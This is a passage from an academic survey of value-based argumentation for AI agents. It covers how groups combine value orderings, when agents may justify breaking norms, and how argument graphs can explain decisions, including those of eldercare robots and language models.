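The only value-based arguments all three ministers accept are the two unattacked objections, to the loss of freedom and to the cost of education. An argument for acting has to survive these objections, and one minister who ranks an objection's value above the argument's is enough to exclude it. The agreed set therefore contains no action, and Ben gets his way because doing nothing is the default. Without Ben, the other two could install cameras.

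People can also agree on an action without sharing an argument for it. Suppose two ministers both rank the budget first. After that, one ranks life, then freedom, then compliance, while the other ranks compliance, then freedom, then life. Both would install cameras, the first to save lives and the second to enforce the speed limit, but each rejects the other's argument. A program that looked only for shared arguments would miss this agreement, so programs should also compare the recommended actions.

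### Deliberating

If the members don't already agree, they can try to work out shared criteria through deliberation. In *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* (2013), Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton distinguish deliberation from persuasion by whose criteria the decision has to satisfy. People being persuaded are entitled to apply their own criteria, whereas in deliberation nobody's criteria have priority and the participants construct a rule for the whole group.

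In their example, three colleagues are choosing a restaurant. Harry wants Thai food, Jane wants good, healthy food, and George wants good food at the lowest cost. When Harry sets out to persuade the others, he convinces Jane that Thai food is healthy, and George that the Thai Palace costs no more than La Zingara, an Italian restaurant, even with the cab fare. They go to the Thai Palace. When the three deliberate instead, they choose La Zingara, although their tastes have not changed.

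During the deliberation, group members propose features that might matter, and a feature enters the shared rule when another member endorses it. They agree on good food, atmosphere and wine, which both restaurants offer. Harry then suggests distance as a tie-breaker, and La Zingara is closer. Distance was not in anyone's original rule, which fits Searle's view that preferences can emerge from reasoning. Nobody endorses Harry's wish for Thai food, so the group drops it.

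The participants use the same six speech acts in both kinds of dialogue. Asking "why" and retracting a claim work the same way in each, but the other four differ:

| Speech act | In persuasion | In deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the listener reveals a feature that she requires | the speaker offers a feature for the shared rule |
| Question | the listener asks about a feature that she requires | the speaker proposes a feature without knowing which option has it |
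| Concede | the listener accepts a fact and admits that it matters to her | the speaker endorses a feature for the shared rule |
| Since | the speaker gives a reason that the questioner will accept | the speaker adds to the shared rule a feature that someone else has raised |

Mistaking persuasion for deliberation, or the reverse, can do harm because the same words may be used in both. When Jane remarks during the deliberation that a fast food restaurant lacks atmosphere, she indicates only that she is willing to include atmosphere in the shared rule. In a persuasion dialogue, the same remark would commit her to rejecting any restaurant without it. A persuader who is losing can also exploit this similarity by shifting to deliberation, where the listener can no longer insist on her own criteria. Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation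 Dialogues*, likewise stress that both parties need to recognise which kind of dialogue they are in.

A participant who can defend a criterion as essential can impose it on the group. If one person has a train to catch, the whole group needs quick service or must give up eating together. In the ministers' case, Cleo might show that there is no money for education. Ada and Cleo both rank life above freedom, so the group could then settle on cameras. But if Ben could show that privacy was just as essential, both policies would be ruled out, and the ministers would have to negotiate or vote.

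Deliberation can also leave out facts that matter. George supports La Zingara partly to save the $10 cab fare, but a meal there costs $25 and one at the Thai Palace costs $15, so the totals are equal. Harry points this out when he is trying to persuade George, but nobody mentions it in the deliberation. (The printed rule also requires that no other suitable restaurant be quicker. With the meal included, the Thai Palace takes 70 minutes and La Zingara 95, so the rule selects La Zingara only if "quicker" refers to the journey.)

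The dialogues show that the type of dialogue can change a decision, but because they are invented, they aren't evidence that arguing improves it. A test of that would give similar groups the same information, let only some of them exchange reasons, and compare their decisions.

### Combining the orderings

If discussion fails, the ministers can vote on each pair of values. Ada and Cleo rank life above freedom, Ada and Ben rank freedom above the budget, and Ben and Cleo rank the budget above life. Each vote is two to one. Although each minister's view is an ordering of the values, the majority results form a cycle, so they are not an ordering and therefore not an audience.

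The ministers could still apply the three results to the graph. They would install cameras because life outranks freedom, and reject education because the budget outranks life. But if they learned that motorists will ignore the cameras, the only argument left for installing them would be the income from fines, which the group rejects because freedom outranks the budget. Under every complete ordering that favours cameras over education in the first case, the ministers would keep the cameras in the second. No complete ordering therefore produces both of the group's decisions, and the ministers would struggle to explain them together.

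Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, use the Borda rule as an example of a method that always produces an ordering. Each person gives each value one point for every value they rank below it, and the group ranks the values by their totals. For the ministers, life, freedom and the budget all get the same total, so the tie-breaking rule determines the decision.

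No other rule avoids every difficulty. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 applies to rules that turn any set of individual orderings of three or more options into a group ordering. Such a rule must have at least one of these defects:

- It can overrule a preference that everyone shares.
- It can let the group's ranking of two options depend on how people rank other options.
- It always copies the same person's ordering.

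Borda has the second defect, and Lisowski and colleagues' example shows how this can matter. Three experts are advising a city on whether to ban diesel cars to protect the environment. One objection, based on fairness, is that artisans can't afford new cars, and the reply is that the city can subsidise them. Another, based on infrastructure, is that electric cars need too many new charging stations, and the reply is that the city can build some. An economic argument, that the city has no money to spare, attacks both replies. The final argument is that health justifies the spending. It promotes the environment, as the argument for the ban does, and it and the economic argument attack each other.

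| | Ordering | Accepts the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | economy > infrastructure > fairness > environment | no |
| Expert 2 | economy > environment > fairness > infrastructure | yes |
| Expert 3 | fairness > environment > economy > infrastructure | yes |
| Borda | economy > fairness > environment > infrastructure | no |

Two of the three experts accept the ban, but the ban fails under their combined value ordering. Expert 2 accepts it because she or he thinks the environment outweighs the harm to artisans, and Expert 3 because subsidies would, in that expert's view, prevent the harm. Each reason fails when the experts vote on it separately, because a majority ranks fairness above the environment and a majority ranks the economy above fairness. Lisowski and colleagues compare the choice between combining values and combining graphs to the "discursive dilemma", in which a group's views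 on the premises conflict with its view on the conclusion.

Now suppose that Expert 2 ranks infrastructure above fairness. No argument about either value attacks an argument about the other, so her defeat graph and verdicts stay the same. But fairness loses a point and ties with the environment at four points. If the tie-break favours the environment, the ban becomes acceptable under the combined ordering, although nobody has changed how they rank the environment against fairness.

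Lisowski and colleagues prove that only rules without Arrow's second defect are immune to such invisible differences in general. With three or more values, these rules must have one of the other two defects. The problem cannot arise with only two values, or when, for every pair of values, an argument promoting one attacks an argument promoting the other, because each person's graph then shows the part of their ordering that matters.

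### Combining the graphs or the verdicts

People who prefer not to reveal their orderings can submit their defeat graphs instead, and the group can keep each attack that a majority thinks succeeds. For the diesel ban, this gives the same graph as the original Borda ordering.

A majority vote on each attack can also produce a graph that no ordering of the values could. Suppose the ministers have one argument for each of life, freedom and the budget. The freedom argument attacks the life argument, the budget argument attacks the freedom argument, and the life argument attacks the budget argument. Each of the three ministers thinks a different attack succeeds and the other two fail. The majority therefore deletes all three attacks, and the group accepts every argument. No minister accepts more than two arguments, and no ordering can make every attack in a ring fail. If the attacks are reversed,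 the majority keeps them all and the group can't accept any of the arguments.

Lisowski and colleagues prove that changing the required number of votes does not solve the problem in general. Their broader result uses three arguments with different values, each attacking the other two. Each ordering of the values produces a different graph. A rule that combines these graphs and always returns one that some ordering produces therefore also combines orderings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it.

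Lisowski and colleagues propose a combined method. The group collects the participants' graphs, finds an ordering that explains each one, combines those orderings and applies the result to the original attacks. The resulting graph can therefore always be explained by an ordering, and nobody has to disclose their own. But several orderings may explain the same graph, so someone has to choose which one to attribute to each participant. In the diesel case, this choice could determine whether Expert 2's graph helps to defeat the ban or to pass it. Lisowski and colleagues fix the choice in advance, which makes the method predictable but no less arbitrary. A simpler method is to adopt one participant's entire graph, which is coherent but ignores everyone else wherever they differ.

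A different drawback of voting on verdicts is that most of the group can support a decision while most also reject the only justification for it that the accepted arguments allow. In the diesel case, majorities accept the ban, the two objections to it, and the argument that there is no money, which is exactly Expert 2's position. To defend that position, the group would have to say that the environment outranks fairness, which Experts 1 and 3 both deny.

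### Checking that the disagreement is about values

Combining orderings makes sense only if people's graphs differ because they rank values differently. Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2016), in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, ask when we can explain a collection of defeat graphs by one attack relation, one assignment of values and a separate ordering for each person. If the attack relation is known and the assignment of values is open, each person's graph must meet three conditions:

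1. Every defeat in the graph is one of the known attacks.
2. The attacks that the person leaves out do not form a cycle.
3. If a chain of omitted attacks leads from one argument to another, the person does not keep a direct attack from the first to the last.

The third condition holds because preferences are transitive. If x's attack on y fails and y's attack on z fails, the person must prefer z to y and y to x, so an attack by x on z must fail too. (These conditions allow a person to leave some values unranked. Requiring complete orderings makes the test stricter.)

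If nobody knows the attack relation, a program can use every defeat that appears in anyone's graph in its place, then check each person separately in polynomial time. Finding an explanation with few values is harder. If people may know of different arguments, deciding whether a given number of values is enough to explain the graphs is NP-complete in general, because it can encode the problem of colouring a graph so that no two linked nodes share a colour.

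Suppose one person says that x defeats y, another that y defeats x, and a third that neither defeats the other. The first two claims require x and y to attack each other, so the third person would have to prefer each argument's value to the other's, which no ordering allows. Airiau and colleagues suggest that a debating program could then ask the third person whether she really sees no conflict. She may understand the arguments differently or associate them with different values, and combining orderings would not resolve either disagreement.

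### The Jiminy advisor

An automated device may have to make decisions for people who never meet. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose giving each stakeholder an "avatar" inside the device, a set of norms representing that stakeholder's views. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The law's norms support calling the police. The parents' norms support telling only the parents, and the manufacturer's norms protect its customers' privacy.

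The resulting graph has two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against. The system then uses a value ordering to choose between them, whereas Bench-Capon's method uses the ordering to remove attacks before computing extensions. The example ranks legality first and health last. Under what Liao and colleagues call the "democratic" comparison, the extension with the highest-ranked value is chosen, so the home calls the police. Under the "elitist" comparison, which compares the lowest-ranked value in each extension, the two tie because both include health. Both comparisons require an ordering that all the stakeholders share, and this version assumes that one exists.

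Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, drop that assumption because the stakeholders may not agree on any ordering. They also reject majority voting and any fixed ranking of the stakeholders. Their system tries three methods in turn:

1. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph, in case the arguments already resolve the conflict.
2. It pools their norms, so that a norm from one stakeholder can support an argument that uses a norm from another.
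3. If the conflict remains, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in that context.

Their example of a smart speaker shows how pooling the norms can produce new arguments. In the example, the law's norms require companies doing business in Norway to comply with the EU's data protection regulation, but don't define what counts as doing business there. The manufacturer's norms count a company registered in Norway as doing business there. Together, these norms produce an argument that the manufacturer must comply. This argument conflicts with another of the manufacturer's norms, which requires the speaker to collect data without permission if it detects a serious danger.

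The stakeholders have to supply their norms in advance because an artificial agent may need to decide in real time, without waiting for messages from them, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the system can therefore handle only the kinds of situation the stakeholders foresaw. The third method also brings back part of the original problem, since someone has to write the precedence rules. These rules can be fairer than a fixed ranking because they depend on the context, but they still overrule somebody and may leave a dilemma unresolved.

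### Choosing a method

The methods differ in whom they can overrule and in what the group can say to those people:

| Method | Who can be overruled | Reason the group can give |
|---|---|---|
| Act on what everyone accepts | nobody, but anyone can block a change | a shared argument, or a different one for each member |
| Deliberate | anyone whose criteria nobody else endorses, unless they are essential | the agreed rule |
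| Combine orderings with Borda | anyone, and even a majority on a particular pair of values | an ordering, though perhaps one that nobody holds |
| Vote on each attack | the minority on that attack | sometimes none that fits an ordering |
| Vote on verdicts | the minority on that verdict | sometimes none, or one that most members reject |
| Adopt one member's graph | everyone else | that member's ordering |
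| Jiminy | any stakeholder who loses the argument or lacks precedence | the winning arguments and any precedence rule used |

A public body that has to give reasons and treat later cases consistently needs an agreed rule or a combined ordering. It should then expect some decisions that most of its members would have made differently, as with the diesel ban. A group making a single choice has less need for a common justification. It can vote on the action and let members keep their own reasons, as with the two ministers who want the same cameras for different purposes.

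## Justifying when an agent should follow or break a norm

A norm is a rule about what people must, may or must not do, such as a law, a moral principle or a social convention. A group that has agreed on a norm expects its members, and any agents acting for them, to follow it. But an agent will eventually meet a situation that nobody foresaw, in which following the norm would defeat its purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) argue in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* that the agent should then use the values behind the norm to decide whether to break it, and how.

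### Bollards, penalties and reasons

The simplest way to enforce a norm is to make the forbidden action impossible. A council can keep cars out of a park by putting up bollards, and a programmer can do the same to an agent by deleting the forbidden transitions from its model. The designer can then prove that the agent will never break the norm in the situations the model covers. But if someone has a heart attack in the park, the bollards also keep the ambulance out, and that person may die because of a measure meant to protect people there.

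Another approach is to give the agent explicit rules and penalise it for breaking them. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, distinguish penalties that compensate for a violation, such as library fines, from penalties meant to deter it. Both kinds discourage justified violations as well as unjustified ones. The authorities could waive the penalty if they agreed the violation was justified, but often they don't agree, as Gandhi and Mandela found. An agent that expects to escape punishment may also break the norm for no good reason.

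Bench-Capon and Modgil prefer to let the agent reason about values. They follow the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that wise people think hard about an important moral question and then turn their answer into a simple principle they can reuse. An agent can likewise follow a norm in familiar situations without repeating the reasoning, but in an unfamiliar one it goes back to the practical reasoning scheme and builds arguments for and against doing what the norm requires. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect a complete system to also need logics of obligation and perhaps numerical calculations.

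### How values justify a norm

Their example is Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each insect can either play or work to produce a surplus of food. An insect that plays has no food in winter and must ask the other for some. The practical reasoning scheme gives arguments on both sides. Playing brings pleasure now but risks death, while working is unpleasant but makes a feast possible later. An agent that ranks life above pleasure will work, and a society that shares this ranking can adopt a norm against playing.

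The society also has to decide what happens in winter to those who played. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite simulations in which norms collapsed unless agents punished both violators and anyone who failed to punish them. They therefore consider a norm against giving food to the idle. The values used so far don't justify this norm, because an ant that refused food would be ranking its own pleasure in feasting above the grasshopper's life. So they add justice as a value, which the ant promotes by refusing, and rank it above the grasshopper's life. Alternatively, a society could add mercy and require people to grant the first request for food but no later ones.

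### Passing a parked car

An agent can justify breaking a norm with the same kind of argument. UK law requires drivers to keep to the left. Its purpose is to prevent collisions, which promotes both safety and progress. Suppose a driver comes up behind a stationary obstacle, such as a parked car, while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Both drivers could stop safely. Each can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions. The values are the safety and progress of each driver and the safety of pedestrians.

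| Our driver | Oncoming driver | Result | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| continues or slows | does anything | hits the obstacle | own progress and safety |
| stops | does anything | waits behind the obstacle | own progress |
| changes lane | continues or slows | head-on collision | progress and safety of both drivers |
| changes lane | stops | gets past | the other driver's progress |
| changes lane | changes lane | the other car presumably hits the obstacle | the other driver's progress and safety |
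| changes lane | mounts the pavement | gets past | perhaps pedestrians' safety |
| mounts the pavement | does anything | gets past | perhaps pedestrians' safety |

Three of our driver's five options obey the law, but each demotes at least one of the values the law is meant to promote. This is a reason to consider breaking it, by changing lane or mounting the pavement.

When an action affects several values, Bench-Capon and Modgil consider only the one that the audience ranks highest. We can therefore compare the driver's options by the most important value that each puts at risk. Here are the results for three orderings:

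| Ordering | The other car may not stop | The other car will stop | Nobody is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: everyone's safety > own progress > other's progress | stop | change lane | change lane |
| Courteous: everyone's safety > other's progress > own progress | stop | stop | change lane |
| Selfish: own progress > own safety > others' safety > other's progress | mount the pavement | change lane | change lane |

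If nobody is coming, changing lane demotes no value, so all three drivers break the law by changing lane. Stopping would delay them, and mounting the pavement might injure a pedestrian, even if one is unlikely to be there. The drivers' values therefore determine which violation they choose as well as whether they commit one.

If the other car may not stop, the cautious and courteous drivers wait. The selfish driver mounts the pavement, because waiting and colliding would both delay her. If the other car will stop, only the courteous driver still waits. The agent therefore needs to predict what the other driver will do. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that it could construct arguments about the other driver's likely choice or calculate the expected value of each option.

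### Exceptions and violations

Drivers meet parked cars on almost every journey and shouldn't have to repeat this reasoning each time. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, represent an established norm as an argument that attacks the argument for the forbidden action. It replaces the value-based arguments that originally justified it. Because an extended framework lets arguments attack attacks, it can distinguish two reasons for not doing what the norm requires:

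- **An exception** attacks the norm's attack on the forbidden action. If an insect is too ill to work, the norm against playing still stands but does not apply, and the insect can follow its own preferences without violating anything.
- **A justified violation** relies on an argument that defeats the norm itself. The agent has broken the norm but can justify, or at least excuse, what it did.

If the same justified violation keeps occurring, the society can make it an exception to the norm. An exception may also attack the argument for the action that the norm requires, and the agent then has to do the opposite. In an extended framework, a permission cancels a prohibition without requiring the action. In a system that enforces norms by deleting transitions, a permission adds nothing, because any action that remains is already allowed.

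Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the method to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches. In their model, the amendment attacks the argument for searching someone to enforce the law, unless the police have a warrant. In *Carroll v United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed the police to search a car without a warrant because the car could have left the jurisdiction before they obtained one.

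Later cases raised the question of whether this exception holds when the police have time to get a warrant. The argument that they could get one attacks the exception. But people expect less privacy in a car on a public road, which blocks that attack. If the car is on private land, the claim of lower expectations fails, so the attack succeeds and the police need a warrant. The framework can represent these steps without treating the amendment as violated or defeated.

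### Which design suits which system

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2020) compares designs based on three ethical traditions. He assumes that the designer holds the ethical theory and that the agent only has to behave in a way we would consider ethical in a person.

A rule-based agent can be built without the forbidden options. Bench-Capon thinks this is adequate for small systems in which the designer can foresee everything, such as an electronic market that offers traders only legal moves. A consequentialist agent searches for the action with the best results, as a chess program does. It can handle larger problems if they are well defined and it knows what the other agents want. For less well-defined problems, he recommends an agent based on virtue ethics, which evaluates arguments using an ordering of values that reflects virtues and excludes vices such as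 selfishness.

Bench-Capon illustrates the difference by giving the grasshopper a gun that is not in the ant's model. A consequentialist ant refuses to hand over food and is shot, because it did not foresee this. A rule-following ant may be shot too, but it has done nothing wrong by its own standards. A value-based ant can add the grasshopper's threat to its graph as a new argument and give up the food to save its own life. Bench-Capon acknowledges that an agent open to other people's arguments is also open to their lies and threats.

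This comparison favors the value-based ant because only that ant can take in new information. A consequentialist ant that could add the gun to its model would also hand over the food, and a value-based ant that ignored the threat would have the same incomplete model as the others.

Value-based agents have a clearer advantage when we judge a decision afterwards. Suppose a chess player's team needs a win, but the player forces a draw because continuing would lose against best play. If the player were a consequentialist program, we could defend the draw by showing that it maximised the program's expected score. In a graph of arguments, the team's need for a win appears as an objection to the draw, and the player can override it only by ranking personal results above the team's.

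### Can an agent justify anything?

Critics can object that an agent free to weigh its norms will find a reason to break any of them. Bench-Capon notes that Hare's later work recognised a similar danger in people, who "cook" their moral reasoning under stress to suit themselves. Bench-Capon replies that artificial agents should not be vulnerable to stress. But even without stress, an agent can reason badly in its own favour if a norm obstructs its goal and it has some freedom in building the graph.

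A fixed ordering of values removes part of that freedom, because the agent can't rank safety above progress in one case and reverse them in the next. It can still choose convenient facts. The cautious driver obeys the law if the other car may not stop, but breaks it once she assumes it will. The agent can also choose convenient labels. The grasshopper starves whether the ant refuses it food for pleasure or for justice, but the ant is called selfish in the first case and dutiful in the second.

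One safeguard is to put the burden of proof on the case for breaking the norm. The agent would have to assume that the other car may not stop unless the agent had good evidence that it would, and someone else would have to approve the labels in advance. This would prevent some justified violations, but far fewer than deleting the option of changing lane would.

### Can others rely on it?

Norms also help people predict what others will do. Bench-Capon accepts this and expects even value-based agents to need norms, since each would otherwise have to reproduce the reasoning of all the others. In the traffic example, suppose both drivers have the cautious ordering. Our driver expects the other to stop, so she changes lane. He expects her to obey the law and wait, so he continues, and they collide head-on. The law determines which of them should give way, which their shared ordering does not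 do.

Bench-Capon and Modgil say that we can rely on agents with the right capacities to make moral choices. Even if so, we may not be able to predict which choices they will make, and drivers need to predict each other's choices. A modeller could add predictability as a value that is demoted whenever an agent breaks a norm someone else is relying on. If predictability ranks above progress, the cautious driver waits for the other car to pass and changes lane when the road is clear. Valuing obedience for its own sake would work less well, because a driver who ranked it above progress would stay behind the parked car even on an empty road.

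### Which orderings are acceptable

The verdict still depends on the value ordering, so critics can say that the method only moves the moral question to the choice of ordering. Bench-Capon responds by restricting which orderings are permissible. Using Maslow's hierarchy, he calls it selfish to rank one's own higher needs above someone else's more basic ones, and does not allow an ethical agent to do so. An agent may, but need not, sacrifice its own basic needs for someone else's higher ones.

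This constraint excludes the selfish driver, because safety is a more basic need than arriving sooner. The cautious and courteous drivers remain, and they disagree only when the other car will stop. Every permitted audience waits if the other car may not stop, and changes lane if nobody is coming. Formally, the constraint limits the set of audiences in the same way as Atkinson and Bench-Capon's requirement that every audience rank truth first.

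The constraint needs a defence because Maslow's theory describes what motivates people and does not by itself show what they ought to prefer. In their 2019 paper, Bench-Capon and Modgil include the hierarchy in the graph as an argument against ranking pleasure above life, so others can challenge it. The constraint also does not stop an agent from naming whichever value conveniently justifies its action. The ant may not let the grasshopper starve for the sake of a feast, but it may still do so for the sake of justice, which is not one of the ant's personal needs.

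Bench-Capon and Modgil also suggest learning acceptable orderings from court decisions and from stories with a moral. These sources can disagree. They use the same model for the fable, which favours justice over mercy, and for the parable of the Prodigal Son, which favours mercy when a father feeds a son who has wasted his inheritance. Courts can also be harsh. They note that Victorian England transported people for stealing food, so an agent that learned its values there might well have condemned Hal for taking the insulin. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that several orderings may be morally acceptable, and think that some diversity among agents could be useful.

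A designer can combine the approaches by deleting the few actions that no acceptable audience would choose, treating other norms as defaults, and using value-based reasoning when following a default would defeat its purpose. Each deletion brings back some of the rigidity of the bollards, so the designer should delete an action only if choosing it wrongly would do more harm than lacking it in an emergency.

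We have little practical evidence about how well any of this works. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe only a fragment of the traffic model and work through it by hand. Programs exist for value-based practical reasoning, but little published work, even from 2025 and 2026, seems to test an agent that decides when to break a norm and uses its values to justify doing so. A useful test would include cases where breaking the norm is justified and cases where it is only tempting, and count the agent's mistakes in both.

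## Explaining a decision by the values behind it

An agent that breaks a norm should be able to explain why, and so should a government that installs speed cameras despite people's objections. A value-based framework already contains most of what such an explanation needs, because it records the arguments on both sides and whether each was accepted.

### Reading the explanation from the graph

A program can start from an accepted argument for the chosen action and name the value it promotes. It then checks each argument that attacks this one in the original graph. If the attacker is outside the preferred extension, the program reports what defeated it. If the attacker is inside, the objection is still accepted, and the program reports that the audience's priorities outweighed it.

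Take the government that ranks the budget first, then life, freedom and compliance. It installs cameras because of PR1, the argument that they will save lives. Five arguments attack PR1:

| Objection | In the extension? | Why it did not stop the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ob1: motorists may not slow down | no | the evidence refutes it |
| Ob2: slower driving may not save lives | no | the evidence refutes it |
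| PR4: educate motorists instead, to save lives | no | education exceeds the budget, which ranks above life |
| PR5: educate motorists instead, to promote compliance | no | education exceeds the budget, which ranks above compliance |
| NPR1: cameras reduce freedom | yes | life ranks above freedom |

In words, the government could say:

> We are installing speed cameras to save lives. Some people doubted that motorists would slow down, or that slower driving would prevent deaths, but the evidence is against them. The cameras will intrude on people's privacy. We have no answer to that objection, but we think saving lives matters more. Educating motorists would also save lives, but it would exceed our budget, which we rank above saving lives. We are not installing the cameras for the fines, or just to make people obey the speed limit, which would not justify the loss of privacy.

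(A real government would have to cite that evidence.)

A minister would probably prefer to say that the government can't afford education, which presents a priority as a fact. The graph shows the difference, since Ob1 fails under every ordering of values, while PR4 fails only for an audience that ranks the budget above life. An explanation should therefore make clear whether each rejected objection was defeated by a fact or by a preference.

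The method also depends on how the modeller drew the attacks between arguments. With the mutual attacks that Luo and colleagues use, it would classify the objection to stepping into water as refuted, even though the robot does get wet.

The government's explanation also omits whose privacy is at stake. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* assigns each moral reason to one person, so a home robot could say whose objection lost and whose prevailed. It follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Many small objections therefore cannot add up to a decisive one. The paper illustrates the framework with a worked example but does not test it on people.

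### The smallest change that would reverse it

People who ask for an explanation often want to know why the agent did one thing rather than another. A program can answer by looking for the smallest change in the value ordering that would produce the other decision. One way to measure a change is to count the pairs of values whose order it reverses. Starting from budget > life > freedom > compliance, the nearby orderings give these results:

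| New ordering | Pairs reversed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| budget > life > compliance > freedom | 1 | install cameras |
| life > budget > freedom > compliance | 1 | tie between cameras and education |
| budget > freedom > life > compliance | 1 | do neither |
| freedom > life > budget > compliance | 3 | educate motorists |

The contrastive explanation is then:

> If we ranked freedom above life and changed nothing else, we would do nothing instead of installing the cameras. To choose education, we would have to reverse at least three of our preferences, by ranking freedom first, then life, then the budget.

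An opponent of the cameras can learn from this which preference to argue about, and supporters of education can see that winning the argument over privacy would not be enough. The right contrast depends on which alternative the listener has in mind, so the program should ask.

With n values there are only n – 1 ways to reverse a single pair, because the two values must be next to each other in the ordering, so a program can test them all quickly. If none reverses the decision, the program has to try larger changes, and deciding whether any ordering would favour the alternative is NP-complete in general. Sometimes it is better to explain the decision by changing a fact instead of the ordering. This government would also do nothing if slower driving did not save lives, which may be more useful to a listener who shares its priorities.

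### An eldercare robot that justifies its actions

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) adds arguments to a robot that already had a way of choosing its actions. The robot helps an elderly patient and can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage a patient who has not moved for a while, warn that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for another task. Its seven duties include preventing harm, respecting the patient's autonomy and keeping itself ready for work.

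The robot chooses in three steps:

1. It turns its sensor readings into ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medication.
2. A decision tree, learned from an ethicist's examples, scores each action on each duty. The scores run from –2 for a serious violation to 2 for strong satisfaction.
3. A learned "principle" compares the actions in pairs and sorts them.

Each of the principle's ten clauses sets a minimum difference between two actions' scores for every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause. A program learned the clauses from ethicists' judgements about which of two actions was better. Unlike a value ordering, the principle can reflect how strongly an action satisfies or violates a duty.

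Suppose the patient has refused medication after a reminder, and the battery is full. The robot ranks its four best actions as follows:

| Action | Preventing harm | Patient's good | Autonomy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warn the patient | 1 | –1 | –1 | 0 |
| notify the overseer | 1 | –1 | –2 | 0 |
| look for a task | –1 | 1 | 0 | –1 |
| charge the battery | –1 | –1 | 0 | 1 |

Warning beats notifying because it interferes less with the patient's autonomy. Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty here and come last.

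Liao and colleagues turn this ranking into assumption-based arguments. Each action that satisfies some duty gets an argument in its favour, which assumes that the action's consequences are acceptable. Each preference gives an argument that the worse action's consequences are not acceptable, and this attacks every argument that assumes they are. Nothing attacks the argument for warning. The only extension contains that argument and the three that use warning to rule out the other actions.

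They prove that if the robot has a single best action, the framework has exactly one complete extension (an admissible set that contains every argument it defends). This is also the grounded extension, so a cautious reasoner and a bold one get the same justification. They also prove that an action is one of the robot's best choices exactly when it is accepted in some extension.

Both proofs assume that the top-ranked action beats every other action, not just the next one. The ten clauses don't guarantee this. Suppose three actions do the patient equal good and differ only in their scores for preventing harm, respecting autonomy and preventing immobility. Their scores are (1, 0, –1), (0, –1, 0) and (–1, –2, 1). The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. A sorting program would still put one of them on top, but the framework would accept none.

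The robot can explain its action and its reading of the situation separately. It explains the warning by saying that its duty to prevent harm outweighs the violations of autonomy and of the patient's good. It rejects charging because preventing harm is preferable to keeping itself ready, even if doing so violates autonomy somewhat. Warning and charging are equally bad for the patient's good, so that duty does not affect the comparison.

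The robot uses facts and rules about facts to explain how it understands the situation. In a second example, its sensors indicate that the battery is low, that it is fully charged, and that it is abnormal. A low battery is a reason to deny that it is full, but a full battery is a reason to deny that it is low only if the battery is normal. The robot therefore concludes that the battery is low. Having both kinds of explanation helps a patient who objects to a warning. If she has already taken her pills, she needs to correct the robot's facts rather than argue about her autonomy.

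### Actual grounds and reconstructions

When a framework makes the decision, an explanation taken from it gives the actual reasons for that decision. The value ordering in the explanation is the one that produced the result, even if the modeller chose bad labels or left out an option.

When a learned model makes the decision and someone adds a framework afterwards to explain it, the explanation is a reconstruction and may be wrong even if the framework reproduces the decision. Suppose a model trained on past policies recommends speed cameras. The orderings budget > life > freedom > compliance and budget > compliance > freedom > life both give that recommendation, but under the first the cameras are there to save lives, and under the second they are there to enforce the speed limit.

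We can test such an explanation by changing the facts. If slower driving did not save lives, an agent with the first ordering would reject the cameras, while one with the second would still install them. A model that still recommended them could not have been following the first ordering. Passing one test does not prove the explanation, but each further case rules out more alternatives.

The eldercare robot is somewhere in between, because Liao and colleagues added the arguments later but built them from the scores and clauses that the robot uses to choose. The arguments can show which clause favoured warning over charging, but not why the decision tree gave warning a score of –1 for autonomy or which of the ethicists' cases led to the clause. Liao and colleagues leave the link to the cases for future work.

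A language model may follow values other than those stated openly. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a debate system in which users set the weight of each value. Setting a weight to zero removes the value's direct influence on the verdict, but the models still have implicit values from their training. An explanation that listed only the weights could omit a value that affected the result.

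### Language models that decide through a graph

Some recent systems calculate the answer from the argument graph. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) introduced one, ArgLLM, in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then raises or lowers the claim's starting score, and the system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5. Freedman and colleagues describe the graph as a faithful explanation because the answer is calculated from it. By contrast, a model's written chain of thought is not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its answer.

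The calculation is faithful, but its inputs come from the language model. In the published example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument has strength 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. The difference of 0.15 moves the claim's score 15% of the way from its starting point to 1. A neutral start of 0.5 would give 0.575, but the published result is 0.75, which requires a starting score of about 0.71. Most of the final score therefore comes from the model's starting score, which the two arguments don't explain.

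Their tests show the same dependence. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when it answered directly. With a single layer of arguments, it was right 83% of the time when it chose the starting score and 74% when that score was neutral.

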